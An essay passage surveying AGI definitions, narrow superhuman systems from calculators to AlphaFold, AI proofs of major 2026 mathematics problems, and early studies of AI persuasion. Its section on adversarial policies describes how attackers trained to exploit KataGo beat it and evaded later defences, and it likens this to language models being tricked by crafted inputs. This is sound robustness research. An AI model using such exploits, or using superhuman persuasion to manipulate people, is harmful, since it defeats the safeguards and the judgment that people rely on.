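The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who wrote Keep the Future Human, sets the bar for AGI much higher. He calls systems at about the average human level "human-competitive" and those at expert level on most tasks "expert-competitive". His "full" AGI must match top experts at essentially everything and work without help. He suggests imagining the ten most capable people one can think of combined into one person who never gets tired. A superintelligence must far surpass even the combined expertise of humanity. Each standard is stricter than the one before, so a system that meets one also meets all the earlier ones.

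Superintelligence can still seem to arrive before AGI when people use different definitions to date the two. Suppose a machine outperforms everyone at 95% of tasks but is mediocre at the rest, including managing long projects. If 95% is enough under "Levels of AGI", the machine is a superintelligence. But it isn't a full AGI in Aguirre's sense if the remaining tasks are too important to count as minor exceptions. One newspaper could correctly report that superintelligence had arrived and another that AGI hadn't, even if they agreed on everything the machine could do.

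A machine may also become an AGI by Aguirre's definition at the same time as it becomes a superintelligence by someone else's. In the worked example, if a top expert scored 4 on each ability, the machine would become a full AGI in year 5, the same year it became a superintelligence by the weakest-ability rule.

At the other extreme, some definitions of "superhuman" require very little beyond human level. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) uses the term for a general system that beats a human player in at least one game, is never beaten in any other, and, in the opinion of experts, never plays below the human average. If games stand for abilities, the machine in the example meets this standard in year 3, when its agency reaches human level. It becomes an AGI and superhuman at the same time, without any jump in ability, because all its other abilities are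 already far above human level.

### What agreement on a rule would settle

If everyone used the same list of abilities and the same way of combining them, superintelligence could no longer come before AGI. Much of the argument about whether current systems are AGI would also become a matter of measurement.

But people would still have to decide which tasks to include, and how many of each kind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that whoever claims to have built an AGI often chooses the tasks, and can widen or narrow the list afterwards. Suppose an AGI must reach the median human level on 90% of tasks. A system that fails every long project can still count as an AGI if those projects make up 5% of the list, but not if they make up 15%. *The Relativity of AGI* adds that a definition also needs limits on time, computing power and tool use. A system that needs a month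 and a million dollars for a task that takes a person an afternoon might pass under one limit and fail under another.

Agreement on a rule also wouldn't show that the rule is a good guide to what a machine can achieve. With an average, strengths can fully make up for weaknesses, while under the weakest-ability rule they can't at all. In real systems, they partly can. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers make up for a model's poor long-term memory by giving it a very long text, such as all the code for a program. They say this is expensive and doesn't work well for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. They also compare intelligence to an engine that is only as good as its weakest parts, which fits the weakest-ability rule better than the average they use to measure progress.

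Morris and colleagues (2026) take a middle position, suggesting that systems with the right strengths might transform society long before their weakest abilities reach the level of AGI. This probably wouldn't happen if those abilities were very poor, because a system needs some minimum of memory or planning to have much effect. Nobody knows where that minimum is. A machine's average ability is the better guide to its power if more knowledge and speed let it finish a year-long project despite poor planning, but its weakest ability is the better guide if the project fails however much knowledge it has.

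## What calculators, chess machines and AlphaFold show

Machines were better than everyone at particular tasks long before language models existed. The history from calculators to AlphaFold suggests that superhuman skill at one task doesn't spread to others by itself, although engineers can often reuse the method that produced it. If the skill did tend to spread, a machine that was superhuman at one task would soon become a general one.

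### Calculators

Blaise Pascal built an adding machine in the 1640s. Each wheel stood for one digit, and a wheel that turned past 9 moved the next wheel forward by one, just as a person carries a 1. ENIAC, an electronic computer completed in 1945, could do about 5,000 additions a second. A person who took two seconds per addition would need almost three hours to do 5,000.

Arithmetic was easy to mechanise because people already did it by following a few fixed rules, and every sum has one right answer. The rules don't cover which sums are worth doing, so however fast and accurate calculators became over three centuries, a person still had to choose the problem and notice if someone had entered the wrong numbers.

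### Deep Blue

The rules of chess are fixed too, but they don't tell a player which legal move is best. A computer could find out by following every possible game to its end, if there weren't so many. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, put chess at about 35 legal moves per turn and 80 turns per game. The number of possible sequences is therefore about

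$$35^{80} > 10^{123}$$

which no computer could ever examine. Deep Blue looked only part of the way ahead and used a formula to score the positions it reached.

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu explain in *Deep Blue* (2001) how they built the chess machine. Its 480 custom chips examined an average of 126 million positions a second during long searches in the 1997 match. At that speed it could examine about 23 billion positions in three minutes, enough to look about six moves ahead for each player along every line, and further along lines that seemed important. Its formula for scoring positions used more than 8,000 features, such as how well pawns sheltered the king, and the designers set most of the features' values by hand.

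An earlier version of Deep Blue lost 4–2 to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996. The team then more than doubled the number of chips, but spent most of its time before the rematch improving the scoring formula. Deep Blue won 3.5–2.5 in May 1997.

Deep Blue's abilities were limited to chess. Part of each chip was an 8-by-8 grid of circuits matching the squares of a chessboard, so the machine couldn't have played Go however fast it was. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Bostrom's observation that people regarded chess as a pinnacle of human intellect until machines mastered it, and then decided that it wasn't enough. That change was reasonable, though it can look like moving the goalposts. People had assumed that anything able to beat a world champion would need many other abilities, and Deep Blue won without them.

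### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Go has about 250 legal moves per turn and games last about 150 turns, so there are more than 10³⁵⁹ possible sequences of moves. It is also very hard to write a formula that scores a Go position. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist found good rules of thumb, and programs had to learn the game from data.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo's first neural network on 30 million positions from human games, until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. The network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and a second network learned from such games to estimate who would win. AlphaGo used the first network to suggest moves and the second to evaluate positions, so it needed far less search. When it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015, it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. In March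 2016 it beat Lee Sedol 4–1, as Science News' *Computer program bests world champion 4-1 in strategy game Go* reported.

The next version, AlphaGo Zero, didn't use human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe how it started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. AlphaGo Zero then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

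AlphaZero extended this procedure to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, set it out in roughly these steps:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it searches possible continuations, guided by a network that suggests moves and predicts the result.
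2. At the end of the game, the rules determine who won.
3. The program adjusts the network so that its predictions are closer to the actual result and its suggestions are closer to the moves that the search preferred.
4. The improved network guides a better search in the next game, and the cycle repeats.

Step 3 reduces an error, which apart from a term that keeps the network's parameters small is

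$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

Here z is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction. For each move a, the search assigns probability π and the network assigns probability p. If the player lost, the first term is 3.24 for a prediction of 0.8 and 0.25 for a prediction of −0.5. Everything in the formula comes from the rules and the program's own play, so computing power was the only limit on the amount of data. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate games.

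After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program. The fully trained version played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

*Learning to Play* says AlphaZero was the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong. But it was general only in the sense that the same method worked for several games. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and skill at one game didn't give a copy skill at another. The copy that beat Stockfish at chess had never learned Go.

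The method also has strict requirements. According to *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), AlphaZero could master any two-player game of perfect information, in which both players can see everything that matters. Few jobs resemble such games. In business, there is no clear winner after each decision, and nobody can run the same company five million times to see which strategy works.

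### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists need the shape to understand what the protein does. Calculating the shape from the laws of physics takes too much computation, even for proteins of moderate size, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*.

AlphaFold learned from data instead. Laboratories had spent decades working out protein structures and depositing them in a public database, and biologists had collected huge numbers of genetic sequences. *Starting at Go* explains that the sequences help because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution, even if they are far apart on the chain. By comparing related proteins from many species, a program can work out which parts are likely to touch.

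There was also a clear test. In a contest called CASP, held every two years, organisers give competitors the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have found, or are about to find, but haven't published. Competitors typically have three weeks to predict each structure, as *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* describes. The main score is

$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

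where each P is the share of amino acids that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 or 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.) A prediction with shares of 70%, 88%, 96% and 98% would score 0.88. That was AlphaFold 2's average on 96 targets in 2020, according to *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*. Its typical error was about 1.5 ångströms, roughly the width of a carbon atom.

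AlphaFold beat every other program in the contest, and *Structural Models for Roseolovirus U20 And U21* reports that it also beat entries that had human help. But "superhuman" is a slightly odd description, because people find the positions of a protein's hundreds of amino acids by laboratory experiment, not by unaided thought. Researchers have to produce enough of the protein, purify it, prepare a suitable sample and collect good data, and any of these steps can fail. According to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, the public database had structures for only 35% of human proteins when DeepMind applied AlphaFold to them, and many of those structures were incomplete.

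CASP treats the experimental structure as the right answer, so it can't show that AlphaFold is more accurate than an experiment. AlphaFold's great advantage was that it was much faster and cheaper than experiments. DeepMind has used it to predict the structures of about 200 million proteins, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

AlphaFold can't plan a drug trial or decide which disease to study. Hassabis calls his company's scientific models "highly specialized" and thinks the largest breakthroughs will need general systems that can connect different subjects and suggest hypotheses.

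### Beating superhuman Go programs

A superhuman program can have surprising weaknesses even in its own game. AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn ladders, long zigzag sequences of captures that are among the first things human beginners learn. Researchers later found a much more serious weakness in KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict its replies. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early. After the researchers blocked that method, a new attacker learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was usually over 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move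 before the capture.

The ring attack won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions before each move, which is more than enough to make KataGo superhuman against ordinary opponents. The attack still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million, though the researchers played only 50 games at that setting. One of them, a strong Go player, learned the attack from the game records and beat a leading KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

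The attacking program was a terrible Go player that lost to amateurs. This makes it impossible to rank everyone on one scale of skill. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. If each player had a single rating R that predicted who would win, the ratings would have to satisfy

$$R_{\text{attacker}} > R_{\text{KataGo}} > R_{\text{amateur}} > R_{\text{attacker}}$$

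which is a contradiction.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. This stopped the original attacker, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it started winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One put a defender through nine rounds of training against ever-improving attackers. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the type used in language models. New attackers beat all of them, although more search often helped the defender:

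| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| Extra positions, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Extra positions, December 2023 | Unwise gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Extra positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, new attacker | Ring | 512 | 81% |
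| Nine rounds, same new attacker | Ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) got a more encouraging result. Mixing the two types of network cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 games from the earlier research and didn't train a new attacker against their program. KataGo's developer had also stopped the old attack, so this result doesn't show that the mixed network would withstand a new one.

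Since changing the network didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from self-play, the method that made these programs superhuman. A program that only plays against itself may rarely meet a strategy that it wouldn't use.

The attackers had the advantage of playing as often as they liked against an opponent that never changed. A human champion might also have exploitable habits, if someone could play thousands of games against the champion without the champion learning from them. But a champion who lost to the ring trick would probably work out how it was done after a game or two, and Tseng and colleagues say that even novices can easily learn to defend against it. KataGo couldn't learn from a defeat until its developer retrained it.

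KataGo's average results justify saying that it plays better than any person against opponents who play normally, but not that no person can beat it. By a standard that requires outperforming 100% of humans, KataGo would have stopped being superhuman as soon as one person learned the trick, even though it still played ordinary games as well as before. Someone who wants to analyse a game can rely on the average, but someone choosing software to guard a bank has to consider attackers who look for its weaknesses.

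### What the precedent proves

These machines show that superhuman ability can come decades before AGI. Even if AGI had arrived in 2026, it would have come 29 years after Deep Blue and 81 years after ENIAC.

These systems are weaker evidence that superhuman ability doesn't spread to other tasks. Deep Blue could only play chess, but its designers had built it to do nothing else. AlphaZero's chess network was never trained on medicine, so its ignorance of medicine is little evidence of what a system with more varied training would do. The history refutes the idea that mastering a hard enough task automatically produces general intelligence, but it can't show that mastery never helps with other tasks.

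In each case people did a lot of work before the machine could excel. They chose a problem with a clear measure of success, then supplied the rules or the data. AlphaFold depended on decades of experiments by other researchers. People also carried the successful methods from one field to the next. For example, DeepMind's researchers combined AlphaZero's approach with a language model to make AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements.

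### Whether it applies to language models

Language models learn from text on nearly every subject, and a single network does all the tasks. The main reason earlier machines such as Deep Blue stayed narrow therefore doesn't apply to them, and models that are good at mathematics can also discuss history.

However, a language model can have many abilities without being superhuman at all of them. Its breadth comes mostly from imitating human text, while much of its skill at mathematics and programming comes from further training on problems whose answers a computer can check. This further training resembles AlphaZero's, and Hassabis says the latest Gemini models use some of the techniques DeepMind developed for AlphaGo and AlphaZero. If the older pattern holds within a language model, the model should become superhuman at tasks with a clear score and remain closer to ordinary human ability at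 others.

This roughly fits the AI of 2026, which has proved famous theorems but is still only borderline, in METR's judgement, at designing evaluations. Even borderline ability is an improvement, and it may have come from skill at checkable problems spreading to evaluation design, or from developers training the models on more tasks like it. We can't tell which from correlated benchmark scores, because developers usually improve their training in many subjects at once.

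A better test would take two copies of the same model and give one of them a lot of extra training, only in formal proofs. If that copy also became much better at running a long research project, superhuman skill in one area would be carrying over to another, which never happened with Deep Blue or AlphaZero. If only its proofs improved, superhuman skill would still be confined to one area, as it was in those systems, even though the model has broad knowledge.

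The weakness of Go programs may carry over more directly to language models. Tseng and colleagues point out that these models also fail badly when people design inputs to trick them, and they expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended work than in Go. A language model's average benchmark score therefore shows even less about its worst mistakes than KataGo's record did.

Hassabis expects general systems to use specialised ones as tools, so a model that needed a protein's structure could use AlphaFold. This would give it a superhuman ability without any skill having to spread. But it works only where somebody has already built a suitable tool, and researchers have mostly built superhuman tools for problems with clear scores. Hassabis says that true invention would mean creating a game as deep and elegant as Go, rather than finding a new strategy for playing it. A program can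 use the rules of Go to check whether it has won, but it has no comparable way to check whether a new game is worth playing.

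## How far AI is superhuman in mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest case of superhuman ability in general-purpose models. In 2026 AI systems proved many statements that mathematicians had tried for decades to settle. But most of these results answered questions that people had already stated precisely. There is much less evidence that AI is better than people at choosing problems or building theories, and it often explains its proofs badly.

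### From olympiad problems to open problems

The olympiad problems that AI systems solved in the summer of 2025 were meant for school students. By February 2026 OpenAI was trying a model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems that experts had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that without expert review it is hard to tell whether an answer to such a problem is correct.

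Many of the AI models' earlier "solutions" to open problems were only answers they had found in the existing literature. In May the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers revised his opinion of the models considerably. *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026) describes how the model produced a piece of PhD-level research in about an hour, with no serious mathematical input from him. Later that month OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a central conjecture about how many pairs of n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946.

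Benjamin Todd reported in October that models had scored 94% by September on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems written to test AI. He had been more optimistic than most forecasters, but had predicted only 32% by the end of the year.

According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, the best-known results up to August were counterexamples. A counterexample needs only one object for which a claim fails, so a model can keep guessing until it finds one, whereas a proof has to cover every case. But Gowers wrote at the time that models could also prove difficult statements. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, of which only 78 were counterexamples, as *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems, and it counted 63% of the 372 results, or about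 234, as full solutions. The average result took three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

In late November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis already felt like "last week's news". His post, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), was about two newer results.

### The Navier–Stokes equations

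The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", reaching unlimited speed in a finite time.

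OpenAI's system proved that it can, in a version of the problem that allows a smooth outside force. The fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up, while its total energy stays finite. The proof would be easy if the force could be infinite too. Rearranging the first equation gives

$$f = \frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u + \nabla p - \nu\,\Delta u$$

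so any incompressible motion solves the equations if you choose the force to match it. The hard part is finding a motion that blows up while the enormous terms on the right cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had done much of the groundwork. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they combined infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a solution that blows up. The force they needed wasn't smooth, but the AI system found a way to keep it smooth.

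According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and it set a new internal model to work on all the open ones, along with some easier problems. For the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups of agents tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can blow up. Nearly 100 agents then solved an easier problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours.

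Staff responded by moving agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and giving them this solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

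The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes sent each other 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or nearly 100 billion words. A person typing 40 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 20,000 years to write that much. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

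The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used AI to solve several related problems. Buckmaster's statement seemed to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from their work. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

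### Local smoothing

In 1991 Christopher Sogge conjectured that waves can focus very sharply only briefly, so that at a typical moment they are much less concentrated than in the worst case. OpenAI's models proved this local smoothing conjecture in every dimension, as the company announced on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

The proof also settles two other conjectures that follow from local smoothing. One is Stein's restriction conjecture, about the frequencies that make up a wave. The other is the Kakeya conjecture, about sets that contain a line segment of length 1 in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but according to the conjecture it must have the same dimension as the space around it.

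Human mathematicians had previously proved only special cases. They proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. The key to the general proof was a new auxiliary equation, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day.

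### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

Quantum computers can solve some problems exponentially faster than ordinary computers, usually because the input contains a hidden pattern. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis showed that, if a certain conjecture about polynomials is true, quantum computers can't achieve an exponential speedup on random inputs for problems with yes-or-no answers.

The conjecture concerns the influence of each bit of the input. For a polynomial g, the influence of bit i is

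$$\text{Inf}_i(g) = \text{average of } \left(g(x) - g(x^{(i)})\right)^2$$

where x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the input x with bit i flipped, and the average is over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives an example with four bits:

$$g(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$$

Flipping bit 4 always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influences of bits 1, 2 and 3 are only 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. It therefore makes sense to read bit 4 first when estimating g from as few bits as possible. The possible values of g range from 0.1 to 0.9 before bit 4 is read. They then narrow to between 0.1 and 0.4 if the bit is 0, or between 0.6 and 0.9 if it is 1.

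A quantum computer's probability of answering yes is a polynomial of this kind, with values between 0 and 1. Its degree d is at most twice the number of times the computer queries the input. According to the conjecture, if such a polynomial varies much at all, some bit has an influence of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of d, however many bits there are. If so, an ordinary computer can estimate the quantum computer's probability of answering yes by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit until the polynomial is nearly constant. This does not take exponentially more queries than the quantum computer needs.

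The startup PSI (Physical Superintelligence) ran an unreleased Anthropic model inside its own research software. The system had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of the run, and Lean accepted it. PSI then gave the system related open problems, and the system improved the result twice while working on them. The proof builds on several mathematicians' earlier ideas. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, notes that it isn't clear how much the software contributed and how much the model did. He thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture too, given some more years.

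### Why proof checking suits AI

Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* describes a hypothetical mathematician who gets a letter from a stranger with a proof that may be brilliant or nonsense. Checking it by hand would take hours. If the stranger had written the proof in a language like Lean, a computer could check the logic, and the mathematician would only have to understand the statement of the theorem.

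An AI system is like a stranger who sends thousands of such letters. Suppose a fraction p of its proofs are correct, and a referee accepts every correct proof but also a fraction q of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted proof is correct is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

If half the proofs are correct and the referee misses 5% of the wrong ones, an accepted proof is 95% likely to be correct. On a very hard problem, where only one proof in a thousand is correct, a proof accepted by the same referee is only about 2% likely to be correct. A perfect checker accepts no wrong proofs, so every accepted proof is correct, however rare correct proofs are. Reliable checking therefore matters most on the hardest problems. It also lets a system make as many attempts as its owner can pay for, because wrong attempts only use up computing time.

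Until recently, checking proofs in Lean was of limited use because people had to translate them by hand, which was slow. Models can now do most of the translation, as they did in 17 hours for the Navier–Stokes proof.

A person still has to check that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended, since a correct proof of the wrong statement doesn't establish the intended result. Only 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 372 proofs and repaired 14 others, although Leech and colleagues say that repairs are normal in research mathematics.

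### Proving, choosing, building and explaining

AI is clearly superhuman at proving stated claims, at least compared with any individual. It has settled a couple of hundred open problems across most of mathematics, at three hours each, which no person has ever done. Some of the results contradicted what experts believed. Many of Aaronson's colleagues were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows with their size, was exactly 2. OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. Aaronson hadn't expected proving any value above 2 to be much easier than resolving P versus NP, the most famous problem in his field.

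However, a list of open problems understates human ability because it excludes everything people have already proved. The model also made no progress on about 90% of the 4,000 problems. Tests like First Proof and FrontierMath are fairer in this respect, because they use problems that people have solved but whose answers aren't available to the models. A score of 94% suggests that few such problems are still too hard for the models.

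It is harder to say whether AI beats organised groups. The mathematics profession had failed to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, but it never had 10,000 people working on it together. Genewein and colleagues measure superintelligence against huge teams of experts, and nobody has tested AI against such teams.

Breadth of knowledge seems to be part of the explanation. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved a partial result about how quickly players' chances fall when they must win many copies of a quantum game at once. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that OpenAI's proof of the full result starts where his paper stopped and uses techniques that specialists in other areas of mathematics probably collectively knew. Noah Smith's argument implies that we should see this kind of connection, but it had seemed strangely rare.

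The evidence shows almost nothing about how well AI systems choose problems. People chose the problems in all three main cases, and most of those problems were famous because generations of mathematicians had found them important. An AI system might also be good at choosing problems, but solving well-known ones doesn't test that ability.

It is also too early to judge AI's ability to build theories. The proofs do contain new ideas. The local smoothing proof has its auxiliary equation, and OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, uses a new kind of code. But a theory is valuable because other people can use it to understand many things, and it may take years to find out whether they can use these ideas that way.

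AI is weakest at explaining. In Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), his wife Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has worked for many years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, says the paper is so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI. Its citations are often irrelevant, and related claims are scattered through the text. Buckmaster called the first AI proof that Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read. OpenAI describes its October manuscripts as "raw research data".

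The models may be capable of better write-ups than these. The companies published quickly, and Moshkovitz got a reasonable statement of one part of the argument just by asking GPT-6 Astra. Still, four human experts had to write the readable account of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof.

### Whether solving problems was ever the point

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a joint statement on 11 September. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the full text. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but they say solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

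They argue that solving a famous problem used to require new insights, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until students could learn them from a textbook. If AI companies produce solutions faster than anyone can digest them, the problems will be used up without mathematicians gaining that understanding.

This is an example of jaggedness. People who solve a great problem generally also understand it and can teach it, so mathematicians could measure the ability to solve problems and safely assume the other two, but that assumption fails for AI.

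The economist Joshua Gans isn't persuaded. In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), he points out that mathematicians chose the Millennium problems themselves, accepted a million-dollar prize for each and never excluded computers. When Grigori Perelman solved one of them in 2002, nobody wrote a letter regretting the loss of a landmark. M. Levent Doğan makes a similar complaint in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), arguing that universities have judged mathematicians by their published results for decades, so it is strange to blame machines for being very good at producing them.

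Gowers also declined to sign. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he explains that some mathematicians solve problems to understand, while others, including himself, seek understanding mainly to solve problems. He doesn't want to tell the second group that their attitude is wrong.

The critics are right that mathematicians measured themselves by solving famous problems long before AI could do it. AI is superhuman by that measure, and it would be unfair to drop it now. But the medallists don't deny that AI can solve the problems, and they could still be right about understanding even if the profession rewarded the wrong thing.

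### Long proofs as long work

In the Navier–Stokes run, these systems showed a large part of what long-horizon agency means, as well as mathematical ability. The run lasted more than three days and required the agents to divide up a problem, try different approaches, abandon the bad ones and build on each other's results.

One possible reply is that perfect feedback makes mathematics a special case. If a project has 200 dependent steps and a system gets each one right 99% of the time, it will finish without an error only 13% of the time. But if a checker catches every error immediately, the system can repeat the failed step and will almost always finish. Very little work outside mathematics and programming has a checker like that.

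This reply is only partly convincing, because Lean seems to have been used late. OpenAI describes the Lean translation as a separate stage after the agents had found the Navier–Stokes proof, and the local smoothing proof also came a day before its Lean version. The agents apparently had to judge for themselves which unfinished ideas were promising, and Lean can't do that anyway, since it can confirm that a lemma is true but not that it will be useful.

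Staff helped with some of those judgements, particularly when they moved agents to Navier–Stokes and pooled the groups' ideas. It is also unclear how long the longest chain of dependent steps was. The 10,000 agents wrote about 13 million tokens each on average, but much of that may have gone into separate attempts rather than one long argument. Mistakes are also unusually easy to recover from in mathematics, even without Lean. The problem doesn't change while the agents work on it, nobody opposes them, and an approach that fails on the third day does no damage. By contrast, a company that spends three years on the wrong product can't go back and start again with another.

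## Disputed claims of superhuman persuasion, medicine, forecasting and language

Since 2018, researchers have claimed human parity or superhuman performance for AI in persuasion, medicine, forecasting and language. Some of these claims were wrong, some were premature, and some hold up. A computer can check a proof, but researchers have to test AI against people to find out whether it is better at persuasion or diagnosis. The result depends heavily on which people they choose and the conditions they test them under.

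### What a sound claim needs

A claim that AI is superhuman at a task is convincing if the comparison meets six conditions:

- The researchers say whom the system beat, such as average people, professionals, the best individual or a team.
- The people are good at the task and have a reason to try hard. Online workers on a flat hourly rate may do neither.
- Both sides have the same tools and the same time.
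- The questions weren't in the model's training data.
- The test leaves room above the human score. If people already get 98% right, a system can hardly do better, and wrong official answers lower the ceiling further, as they do in Humanity's Last Exam.
- The test resembles the real task.

Equal time is the most debatable condition, because speed is one of a machine's real advantages. The best solution is to run the comparison both with and without a time limit, which shows how much of the advantage comes from speed.

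### Early experiments on persuasion

In October 2023 Sam Altman predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and said this might have "some very strange outcomes" (Lee, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, 2023).

The first experiments gave him only weak support. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold ten-minute debates on topics such as school uniforms, against either GPT-4 or each other. Some opponents also received basic facts about the person, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds of a person moving towards the opponent's view were 81.2% higher than in ordinary debates between two people. This means that if one of the two kinds of opponent was more persuasive, it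 was GPT-4 with a probability of

$$\frac{1.812}{1 + 1.812} = 64.4\%$$

Without the personal facts, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher, which could easily have been chance. Salvi and colleagues also originally reported that personal facts made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive, but they withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. The human opponents were ordinary participants with little reason to try hard, so the experiment couldn't show that GPT-4 was better than a skilled persuader.

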